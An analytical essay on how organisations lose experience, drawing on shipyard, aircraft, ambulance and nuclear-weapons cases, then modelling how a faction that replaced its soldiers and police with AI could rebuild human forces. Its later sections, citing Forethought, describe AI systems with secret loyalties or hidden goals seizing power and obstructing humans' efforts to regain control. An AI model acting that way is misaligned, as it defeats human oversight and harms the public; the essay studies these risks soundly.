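An organisation that retains 75% of its experience each month loses half of it in about ten weeks, while one that retains 96% takes about 17 months. Small differences between estimates of the monthly rate therefore lead to very different results after a few years. Labour requirements rise by a smaller percentage than the experience lost, because a factory learns more from the first few units it makes than from later ones. A factory that has lost 39% of its experience needs only 17% more labour.

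### Why the shipyard estimates disagree

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. The yards built nearly the same ship and opened at different times, which made it easier to separate each yard's own experience from general progress. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its accumulated knowledge from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75). At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would have kept about 3% of what it had learned, but this figure is extrapolated from monthly variation in yards that worked almost continuously.

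Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original records in the American National Archives. He found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, gives a higher figure for Thompson's result. It quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who wrote in 2025 that Thompson had found a loss of 3–6% a month and that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. At 6% a month, a yard would have 48% of its knowledge left after a year, but at 3% it would have 69%. Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve, and Hidalgo's range may come from only some of them.

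The two studies probably differ partly because Thompson could allow for changes in what the yards built. Some yards switched from plain cargo ships to tankers or other variants, which took more work. A researcher who counts them all as the same ship could mistake the extra hours for lost skill.

If a yard builds the same number of ships, q, every month, K eventually settles at q/(1 − λ), which is four months' output when λ is 0.75 and 25 months' output when λ is 0.96. A low λ therefore makes productivity level off early in the forgetting model. Productivity may also level off because yards have run out of easy improvements, and a researcher who leaves that out of the model will wrongly attribute the levelling off to forgetting.

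Learning and forgetting are hard to measure separately when production is steady. *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's 2000 study of aircraft production, gives the example of a factory whose records would fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. To tell the two apart, researchers need output that rises and falls sharply.

Thompson's data were better, so his result deserves more weight, and 0.75 is a poor basis for any estimate about armies. But a near-zero rate of loss in yards that were busy throughout a war is weak evidence about a yard that has closed.

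### Lockheed's TriStar

Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner because its output was uneven. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, finishing between 4 and 42 a year. Benkard had the direct labour hours for every aircraft, and for the first 112 they followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak with the 181st aircraft, in March 1980, although Lockheed was by then building faster.

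The ordinary learning curve could not fit this rise. When Benkard allowed for forgetting, the model's squared errors fell from 12.9 to 2.9. He then accounted for a shorter version of the TriStar, which Lockheed introduced in 1978, and found that only about 70% of experience carried over between the versions. With this adjustment, his estimate of λ, the share of experience retained each month, rose to 0.96, because some of the apparent forgetting had come from the difficulty of building a different aircraft.

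An aircraft factory can lose experience even when no worker forgets anything. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often could not rehire them. The union contract also let senior workers move into vacant posts or, during layoffs, take the jobs of junior workers, so one opening could move as many as ten people. Each still knew his old job but had to learn a new one. Some assemblies took up to four weeks, so even a worker who stayed in one job might repeat his task only about a dozen times a year.

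Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler causes explain the rising hours at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, in the 1980s. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains that they added strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance to their model. They included grounded aircraft because airlines sometimes demanded that the factory strip parts from unfinished ones. The model closely matched the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, and for the TriStar it gave forgetting a much smaller role.

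They also looked at strikes directly and found that costs at both companies rose slightly just before and just after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. The rise before a strike cannot be due to forgetting. The small rise afterwards does not count strongly against Benkard, because his estimates of forgetting and learning imply that a three-month stop would raise the hours per aircraft by only 8–9%, and managers kept the line running during strikes anyway.

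Benkard had considered the strike at Lockheed in late 1977 and rejected it as an explanation, since the second peak came more than two years later. Parts shortages are harder to rule out, because Lockheed was speeding up production in those years, which is when shortages are likely. But Kleiner and colleagues had no figures for Lockheed's shortages and used a proxy measure, so their test on the TriStar is weaker than the one on the MD-80. If shortages explain part of the rise, the true λ at Lockheed was between 0.96 and 1.

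### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

Researchers cannot tell from factory records whether experience disappears because people leave or because the people who stay get rusty. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated the two causes using records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. The records identified the paramedic on every run. David and Brachet measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes, and allowed for the type of injury, the place, the hour and many other factors. Dispatchers sent the nearest free crew, so experienced paramedics did not systematically get the easier patients.

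A study of ambulance companies first measured experience for each company as a whole, as if it were a factory, ignoring who had worked on which run. By that measure, the companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 24% after a year.

David and Brachet then used paramedics' names to separate the experience of those still working at a company from that of those who had left. Each quarter, a company kept 77% of the experience of those who stayed but only 37% of the experience of those who had left. Skill decay therefore caused a loss of 23%, and departures added another 40 percentage points. Assuming that a complete beginner replaces an average paramedic, David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover.

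At these rates, after a year a company would keep 35% of the experience of its current staff and 2% of that of its former staff. Dissolving a force turns all its members into former staff on the same day. On this evidence, it would do far more harm than leaving them in their posts with little to do.

The 2% figure measures what the company still gained from people who had left, and David and Brachet assumed for simplicity that none of them came back. It therefore does not apply to a recall. A rehired paramedic would bring much of his skill with him, as the recalled American engineers did.

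The 77% figure means that a run last month improves today's performance more than a run last year does. It does not mean that these paramedics, who were still working, forgot basic skills within three months, and it does not by itself measure harm to patients. In David and Brachet's estimates for individual paramedics, losing three-quarters of effective experience would add only about 5% to the time of a run, a little under two minutes.

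Earlier researchers tried to measure turnover by adding hiring and departure rates to their models. When David and Brachet compared each area in Mississippi only with itself, these rates explained almost nothing. A company that loses a twenty-year veteran has the same departure rate as one that loses a beginner. Armies usually publish this kind of figure too, and it would hide the difference between losing a colonel and losing a conscript.

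### Tacit skill and the design of nuclear weapons

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells a story from Hidalgo's work about Moses Brown, a New England manufacturer. Around 1790 Brown owned a cotton-spinning machine that imitated the best English ones, but nobody in his workshop could make it work properly. His production got going only when Samuel Slater, who had run such machines in England, came to repair them. Slater brought the tacit skill that Brown could not get by copying the machine.

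If such skill passes only from person to person, it can be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired without successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make them, even if every document survived.

The evidence came largely from interviews with people at the American weapons laboratories. The designers' computer programs could only approximate an explosion, so they had to judge which results to believe. They couldn't learn this judgment from a manual. They learned it over years of working alongside older colleagues, predicting test results and then seeing how wrong they had been.

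MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed to countries that built atomic bombs after the United States. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later. The Soviet Union needed about four years after the war, though its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American design, and Britain needed about seven, though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If the written design had been most of what a country needed to build a bomb, copying it should have been much quicker than inventing it.

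This comparison is weaker evidence than the interviews because a country also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and neither the Soviet Union nor Britain could put as much money and industry into producing it as the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that the loss would be permanent. Later designers would know that a bomb was possible, would have far better computers and could start with a crude design, but they would need time to reinvent some of what had been lost.

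### Fogbank

The United States accidentally ran something like an experiment on this argument with Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until about 1989, then shut the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

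The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, described what followed in a March 2009 report. The NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The NNSA recognised the risk from the start and planned to build a new plant early, practise on small batches in an existing pilot plant and develop a substitute, but it failed to carry out this plan properly. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, and the NNSA spent about $69 million fixing the Fogbank problems.

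Los Alamos published its own account in 2009. Engineers had built the new Fogbank plant to match the old one as closely as they could, but the old design records were vague in places and some of the new equipment was slightly different. The material the plant produced was not good enough. With the deadline close, the engineers changed several steps at once, and in 2008 the plant made acceptable Fogbank, though they did not know which change had worked.

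They found only later that the process depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials. The impurity had been present in the 1980s, but modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers had never known that it mattered.

The NNSA had lost two kinds of knowledge. The first was a good deal that experienced workers knew but the records left out, which the NNSA could have kept by keeping some of those workers. The second concerned the impurity, which nobody could have told the NNSA about. The old plant had preserved that know-how by buying the same material and treating it the same way every time, so even recalling every retired worker might still have produced bad Fogbank.

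Fogbank supports the claim that weapons knowledge can disappear while the weapons are still in service. Production had stopped only about eleven years before the programme began. But the engineers recovered the process within eight years, at a cost a rich state could easily afford, and they had old samples for comparison. Making a material is also a different job from designing a warhead. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, and nobody knows how well designers trained since then would do on a completely new weapon.

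### British carrier aviation after 2010

Britain, by contrast, deliberately gave up the skill of flying jets from carriers and planned for its return. In October 2010 the government decided to retire the carrier HMS Ark Royal and the Harrier jets that flew from her. The last Harriers left her deck that November. Two much larger carriers were already under construction, but no British jet landed on one until September 2018.

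In the meantime the Royal Navy sent people to its allies. British pilots flew F/A-18s from American carriers, some on combat missions. Deck crews and engineers worked on American ships, and some served with the French. Britain also kept helicopter carriers, so some crews still knew how to run a busy flight deck. Jerry Kyd, the last captain of Ark Royal, later took the first of the new ships, HMS Queen Elizabeth, to sea. The German army had similarly trained its airmen in the Soviet Union in the 1920s.

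The Royal Navy had no output of its own for eight years, but it arranged for q in the equation to stay above zero for a few hundred of its people. Other skills could not be preserved this way. An officer serving on an American carrier learns how the Americans plan and supply a carrier group, but the British had to work out how to do it with their own escorts and supply ships. The F/A-18 also needs a catapult and arrester wires, whereas the British F-35B takes off from a ramp and can land vertically.

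The government declared an initial carrier strike capability around the end of 2020, a little over two years after the first landing. On the first long deployment, in 2021, ten of the eighteen F-35Bs on board belonged to the US Marines.

Those two years are short compared with most of the rebuilding times in Iraq, Germany or Japan, in large part because Britain prepared well. It knew roughly when the ships would arrive and which people to keep in practice, and the United States, which had eleven large carriers, was glad to lend it space on them. The ten-year gap doesn't show how long relearning takes, because its length depended mostly on shipbuilding and aircraft deliveries. The case shows that a small, carefully chosen group can preserve a complicated skill for a decade if it can keep practising.

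### From factories and ships to an army

Benkard distinguishes industries that improve because engineers adjust the machinery, such as chemical plants, from those that improve because workers repeat their tasks, such as aircraft factories. An infantry brigade belongs in the second group, but it rarely repeats its largest tasks, perhaps in one full exercise a year, and it constantly moves people between posts. The Mississippi finding that departures do more harm than rustiness probably applies even more strongly to a brigade, because a cordon needs many people who are used to working together, while an ambulance run needs only two.

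The values of λ are harder to apply to Iraq. All three come from organisations that stayed open and lost people gradually, whereas Order 2 ended every appointment in the Iraqi army at once. A constant monthly rate cannot describe such a sudden loss. A closer model would have a large drop on the first day, as units, files and working relationships were lost, followed by a slower decline as former members aged and moved away. Iraq's new defence ministry suffered mainly from the sudden loss, since it had plenty of former officers but none of the old budget routines.

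An army's experience can also lose value because war changes. A shipyard that reopened in 1950 could have built the same Liberty ship again, but a staff officer who returned after ten years might find that drones had made many of his old procedures dangerous, even if he remembered them perfectly. Benkard's estimate that 70% of experience carried over to a slightly different airliner suggests that even a modest change in the product makes some experience useless.

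The greatest difficulty is measuring how much knowledge an organisation has lost. Lockheed could see within weeks that its aircraft were taking more hours to build, but a peacetime army has no comparable measure. It can count soldiers, vehicles and completed courses, but these don't show how well it would fight, and commanders can often choose exercises they expect to pass. Iraq's army still looked large on paper in 2013, and its weakness became obvious to everyone only when Mosul fell.

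## Estimating how a faction's ability to rebuild human enforcement would shrink

Suppose the political faction ruling a country replaces its soldiers and police with AI systems. In year 0 it stops recruiting and dismisses its human enforcers, including their commanders. In year t it wants them back, perhaps because the AI systems have failed or somebody else has gained control of them. How long would it take to rebuild the human force?

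Any estimate is an extrapolation, because no state has replaced its whole army or police with machines, let alone tried to reverse the change. In Iraq and the comparable cases, governments dismissed people and later hired other people, usually while foreign troops kept order. The figures below show how the main influences combine and which matter most, but are not a forecast for any real country.

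### How far armies and police had automated by late 2026

In Ukraine, machines had taken over many dangerous tasks, but people still ran them. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how human operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya. No Ukrainian infantry took part.

Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*, and 31,398 in October, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. UA.News attributes the January figure to the National Guard alone, but President Volodymyr Zelenskyy counted just over 20,000 missions nationwide in the first three months of the year, which fits TechRadar's version better. Robots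 still handled at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

In the mission UA.News reported, a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator, which the unit responsible called a world first. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to give the robot a three-dimensional model to follow.

People also still decided whether to fire. One widely used Ukrainian attack drone steers itself for the last 500 metres, but its maker told NPR that humans select the target (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). In October the American military research agency DARPA tested four ground vehicles that moved and detected targets by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that a person had to approve every shot.

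Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says complete autonomy is not the goal (UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*). Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine, said late in the year that autonomous drones still fell short of their promise (Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*). The British army was using ground robots to scout for its soldiers, and New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* notes that ground robots tend to lag behind those at sea and in the air.

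Police forces had automated less. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American public safety agencies had received waivers to send drones to emergency calls, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Cincinnati's police cover about 90% of the city with 25 drones, and a police official said at a session sponsored by a drone maker that this let officers skip a call 21% of the time. However, the department took officers off patrol to fly the drones, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*. A defence lawyer also points out in Fernández's *Called 911?* that a drone cannot arrest anyone.

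The United States still had about 1.3 million people on active military duty in 2025 and nearly 800,000 in its reserves, according to *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (Brooks, 2025). No large force was therefore near year 0. Machines were doing more of the work, but many of the people had become their operators, who can still refuse an order and know how their army works.

### Why a ruler might want to do without people

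Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse, and soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal orders has often stopped a leader from seizing or abusing power.

Sufficiently advanced AI could remove this limit. A ruler could replace people with systems trained to obey only him, starting with the army. He wouldn't have to automate all of it, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. He could later replace even the allies who had helped him.

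The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. The forces described above had neither in 2026. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought in 2025 that AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Others disagreed, and the three authors claim only that such AI is likely enough to be worth studying.

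The same report describes several ways a ruler could lose control of his machines. A developer might secretly make them loyal to himself. Someone with much better hacking tools might take over many systems at once, particularly if the systems run the same software. Or the systems might have hidden goals, and could help a leader gain power and later take it from him. A ruler who once depended on soldiers would now depend on whoever really controlled the machines, and that is when he would most want the soldiers back.

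### Coverage and the minimum a new force needs

Coverage, the share of leadership posts that former members could fill, depends on four quantities:

C = R × a × s × w

- R is the number of former leaders per post in the new force.
- a is the share of them who are still young enough.
- s is the share of their former skill that they have after refresher training.
- w is the share who are both willing to serve and trusted by the faction.

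A result above 1 means that there are more than enough veterans, so it counts as 100%.

Because w counts only people who are both willing to return and trusted by the faction, it depends on how much those two groups overlap. Suppose half of the former officers are willing to return and the faction trusts half of them. If these are the same people, w is 0.5. If trust and willingness are unrelated, it is 0.25. If the faction trusts only those who have settled into other lives and don't want to come back, it is zero. In Iraq the officers were probably more willing to return than the conscripts, but the new political leaders trusted them less.

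A force needs veterans in only some of its posts. A battalion of 700 might have 30 officers, and experience matters most in nine of their posts, or 30%: the commander, his deputy, the operations officer, the supply officer and the commanders of, say, five companies. If veterans fill these posts, they can train the lieutenants while the battalion exercises. If the battalion has only four veterans, most companies will have a commander who is learning the job at the same time as his men.

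The estimate therefore uses a minimum coverage of 30%. Rebuilding takes about as long as refresher training and forming units if coverage is above this minimum, and as long as developing new leaders if it is below. The sharp cutoff is a simplification, since a force with 29% coverage would be nearly as well off as one with 31%. Even a force with high coverage would have to form its units again, because dissolution destroys them at once.

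### A worked example

In this illustrative case, the dismissed officers' ages are spread evenly from 25 to 50, and the faction recalls nobody over 55. It wants a force the same size as the old one, so R is 1. Half of the former officers are willing and trusted throughout. After refresher training, officers who return in year 5 have 90% of their former skill, compared with 80% for those who return in year 10 and 60% in year 20.

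| Year | Young enough (a) | Skill (s) | Willing and trusted (w) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 20 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 30 | 0% | – | 0.5 | 0% |

By year 10, for example, everyone who was over 45 at dismissal has passed the age limit. That leaves 20 of the original 25 year groups, or 80%, so coverage is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, or 32%. If skill declines in a straight line between the dates in the table, coverage falls below 30% in about year 11.

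The faction loses its senior officers sooner. These are the people who commanded battalions and brigades or ran their headquarters. Among those who were between 40 and 50 at dismissal, coverage is 45% in year 5, falls below 30% in about year 8, and reaches 20% in year 10 and zero in year 15.

The younger officers cannot simply take their places. A lieutenant dismissed at 30 is 50 in year 20 and still counts as young enough, but he is too old to lead a platoon again and has never held the more senior commands that suit his age. The 12% for year 20 consists entirely of people who were 35 or younger at dismissal, so it would include hardly any former majors and no colonels.

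Some of these inputs come from evidence, but others are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans per post | 1 | Chosen for the example; a state with good staff records could count them |
| Ages at dismissal | 25 to 50, evenly spread | Assumed; real forces have more junior officers than senior ones |
| Recall limit | 55 | Modelled on current British policy |
| Skill in year 5 | 0.9 | Loosely based on tests of American combat engineers, who were not officers |
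| Skill in years 10 and 20 | 0.8 and 0.6 | Guessed |
| Willing and trusted | 0.5 | Guessed |
| Minimum coverage | 30% | Guessed from the posts in one battalion |

Even the age limit for recalling former personnel is a political choice. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, *Sticking Power or Plaster?*, says that British officers are legally liable to recall for life, and other ranks until they are 55 or have been out for 18 years, whichever comes first. In practice the forces recall nobody over 55, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ministers to make it easier to call-up older reservists for war* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's *Major boost to pool of skilled former military personnel* announced plans to raise the maximum to 65, and France has gone as high as 72.

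A recall list also shows little about how many people would come. Forces News reported that about 95,000 people in Britain were liable to recall in 2026, around 5% of veterans, and that the ministry was still working out how many it could call up. A parliamentary committee heard that many of them were in their thirties or early forties, and that the forces would judge fitness case by case (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 32*). Britain last called out this kind of reserve in 1939, according to RUSI, so there is no recent British turnout from which to estimate w.

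### Changing the assumptions

The table varies one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. It again assumes that skill declines in a straight line.

| Assumption | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Below 30% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45% | 32% | 12% | About year 11 |
| 80% willing and trusted | 72% | 51% | 19% | About year 16 |
| One in six willing and trusted | 15% | 11% | 4% | The start |
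| New force twice the old size (R = 0.5) | 23% | 16% | 6% | The start |
| New force a fifth of the old size (R = 5) | 100% | 100% | 60% | About year 24 |
| Recall limit of 65 | 45% | 40% | 24% | About year 17 |
| No recruiting for ten years before dismissal | 45% | 27% | 0% | About year 9 |

Willingness and trust matter most in the early years. Of the six former Turkish pilots Reuters interviewed, one was willing to return. If a faction's dismissed officers returned at that rate, it would be short of leaders the day after the dismissals, because of how it had treated them rather than because of age or lack of practice.

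Age matters more in later years. Multiplying R by five only slightly more than doubles the time before coverage falls below 30%, because by year 30 everyone is over the age limit and coverage is zero whatever the value of R. A higher limit helps, but a man of 64 may be useful in a headquarters or a school and of little use in a rifle company.

The last row is perhaps the most realistic. A government that expects machines to replace its soldiers would probably stop hiring long before it dismissed anyone. In that case the youngest officer is already 35 in year 0, and the pool is empty by year 20 instead of year 30. During the ten years before year 0, the existing officers are still employed, but the faction is already losing its ability to rebuild.

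### Checks against West Germany, Iraq and Syria

West Germany had about 1.6 former career officers and sergeants per post when it began to rebuild. With the other values from the example, the model gives coverage of about 37% in 1959, 14 years after the surrender, but former Wehrmacht and Reichswehr officers held 83% of officer posts that year. To match this, R would have to be about 3.6 instead of 1.6.

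That is quite possible, because the 1.6 leaves out a much larger number of wartime reserve officers and includes posts in the planned force of 500,000, which West Germany had not yet filled. Many wartime officers had also been young, so *a* was higher than in the example. But the model greatly underestimates the time needed. With coverage this high, it predicts that West Germany needed only refresher training and a year or two of exercises, but the twelfth division was not ready for NATO until ten years after recruitment began. Coverage does not measure the availability of barracks, weapons or recruits.

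In Iraq, officers from the old army held about 51% of officer posts in 2008, five years after the dissolution. The example's figure for year 5, 45%, is close to this partly by luck. The old forces were about twice as large as the new ones. If both had the same proportion of officers, R was 1.9, and w must have been at least about 0.3 to produce 51%.

Iraq expected to be short of officers until 2018, even though its coverage of 51% was well above the model's minimum and should have allowed it to rebuild quickly. Majors and lieutenant colonels were scarce, but a single figure for the whole army doesn't show this. The model should therefore calculate coverage separately for each rank.

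Syria gives a better idea of w, though only for a group friendly to the new government. The new ministry had interviewed or kept in touch with some 5,200 officers who had deserted Assad, and at least 3,100 of them, about 60%, were back in service within a year. The share was close to zero among officers who had stayed with Assad until the end. Syria's new army won an offensive in the north-east after one year, although this model implies that Syria should have taken many years to field an army. The army's leaders came from HTS and other rebel groups, which had trained and fought together for years.

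The formula therefore needs another term for leaders who come from an organisation outside the old force. A faction that had automated everything might have no such organisation, though its rivals might have one.

These three checks are a loose test, because anyone free to choose R and w can make the formula fit almost any outcome. A fair test would take the number of veterans and their ages from records, estimate w from a survey, and predict coverage before looking at how many returned. The cases mainly support the idea that a surplus of trusted veterans makes it possible to rebuild after a long gap, and they give much less support to the 30% minimum or the rebuilding times.

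### A militia, a police force and an army

How much the faction loses depends on what kind of force it wants. The times in the table are judgments based on the earlier cases and the coverage figures above. They assume that the faction has money and recruits and that nobody attacks it while it rebuilds.

| Force | Recall in year 5 | Recall in year 10 | Recall in year 20 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
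| Street militia | Weeks to 3 months | Weeks to 3 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Patrol police | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Detectives and riot police | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 years | 4 to 8 years |
| Combined-arms army | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 15 years |

A street militia needs few veterans because it only has to guard buildings, man checkpoints and frighten opponents, so the date hardly matters. The Iraqi volunteers of June 2014 joined militias that already had commanders. A faction without such groups would have to find leaders among former soldiers, party members or criminals, so the times in the last column are longer.

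After 20 years the faction might also struggle to find people willing to fight for it. Forethought compares advanced AI to oil wealth, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to care whether they prosper. If it doesn't need them as soldiers either, it may neglect the favours and loyalties that once tied supporters to it. Even if a militia did turn up, it could be hard to control, as the Iraqi government found.

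New patrol police can start work quickly, as they did in Georgia, but Georgia kept its other police and its army. A faction that had dismissed everybody would have no detectives to pass cases to and nobody to call if a crowd attacked a police station. Detectives and riot police take longer to replace, partly because the detectives' old informants move away or die.

In year 5 the faction could still put former majors and colonels in its headquarters. Three to five years seems a reasonable guess for how long it would then need to build a combined-arms army, in which infantry, tanks, artillery, engineers and aircraft fight together. Japan needed about two years to reach regimental exercises, and Germany needed three to reach 39 divisions of falling quality, but both had advantages that this faction would lack.

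In year 10, total coverage is still just above the minimum, but coverage of the senior posts is only 20%. The faction could form companies fairly quickly but would have too few people to direct them. By year 20, it would have to develop nearly all its commanders. The estimate of 10 to 15 years for developing them starts from the 12.5 years after which American law allows an officer to become a colonel. Iraq's forecast of 15 years is similar, but it was for a much larger army at war.

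The faction might therefore be able to put armed men on the streets of the capital within weeks and still be more than a decade away from an army that could take a defended city. Armed volunteers raised that quickly could hold a ministry against demonstrators, but probably not against military robots that somebody else had taken over.

### What could make rebuilding faster

AI tutors and simulators are the most obvious way to help. If they kept skill after refresher training at 0.9 however long the gap, coverage would rise from 32% to 36% in year 10 and from 12% to 18% in year 20. The gain is small because most of the loss in those years comes from age and from people the faction can't persuade or doesn't trust.

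Tutors could matter much more in training new leaders, because simulated units could partly substitute for the scarce real commands. A captain might plan and run a hundred simulated cordons in a year, with a tutor to show him where each one went wrong. If this halved the 12.5 years, the faction could have its first new colonels in about six years.

Halving the time is an optimistic assumption, because there is no evidence yet that a simulator would do it. A simulator can teach a captain to arrange fuel and choose routes, but his real company commanders have to learn, by serving under him, whether he will send help when they report a gap.

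Stored doctrine would help too, and an automated army might have better records than any human one, because its systems could log every order, route and delivery. But these logs would describe how machines work. A robot convoy needs no rations, sleep or leave, and its commander never has to persuade a frightened crew to drive on. Even good records can miss something important, as the Americans found with Fogbank.

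The faction might not have to replace every machine. If it distrusted only the armed ones, it could leave supply and maintenance automated and recruit people for a much smaller force. In the example, a human force a fifth of the old size would have enough former officers for more than 20 years, although the most senior would still be gone by year 15.

Retaining a core of officers would help most in rebuilding human enforcement, as it did in Germany after 1933. A few thousand officers who commanded real troops, held regular exercises and recruited young people every year would cost little compared with an automated army.

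But a core of armed professionals can refuse orders or stage a coup. If a ruler automated his army to escape that danger, he has a strong reason to keep the core small, choose its officers for loyalty, or abolish it as soon as the machines seem reliable. Saddam chose barely competent relatives as commanders, and such a core could end up with similar leaders.

### What could make it slower

In all the earlier cases where a government rebuilt after a dissolution, another armed force could keep order in the meantime. The imagined faction might have no such force. It could ask a foreign power for protection, but it would then depend on that power as it had once depended on its soldiers.

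Unlike West Germany and Japan, the faction would also have no recent war veterans. If machines fought its wars after year 0, then by year 15 even its youngest former officers would have gone 15 years without a chance to fight. The values of s in the example may not fully reflect how out of date their knowledge would be.

The faction may need the systems it wants to replace in order to rebuild, because they might hold the addresses and service records of former officers, run the payroll and contain the only current training material. If the faction no longer trusts these systems, it can't be sure that the list of former officers is complete or that its messages will arrive. The occupation authority in Iraq was in a similar position because it had no staff list. A paper copy of the officer list, updated every year, would be an inexpensive precaution.

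Equipment could cause a similar problem. An army designed for machines may have vehicles without seats and depots without rifles. Buying the missing equipment is easier than producing colonels, but the faction would have to find factories that still made it and were not controlled by the systems the faction distrusted.

Former officers may also have joined a rival, as some did in Iraq, Haiti and Syria. The model accounts for their absence but not for the strength they add to the faction's opponents.

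In the worst case, the AI systems would obstruct the rebuilding. Systems under a hostile person's control could freeze pay, send recruits to the wrong place or attack the first training camp. So could the misaligned systems that Forethought describes, which would have their own reasons to keep people from regaining power. Coverage would then matter little, because even a faction with 45% of its former officers in reach couldn't assemble them. The times given above apply only if the machines are broken, switched off or still obedient, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely that is.

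The obstacles probably outweigh the help, at least for a faction that wants to bring back human enforcers because it has lost control of its machines. Tutors, simulators and complete digital records all require AI systems that the faction can still trust, and it may have none. It would be better off if the fault were limited to one developer's products and it had bought from several. Forethought recommends that governments use several independent suppliers for military AI, mainly to prevent secret loyalties. A ruler who wanted every system to obey him alone might prefer a single supplier, since he would have only one company to control.
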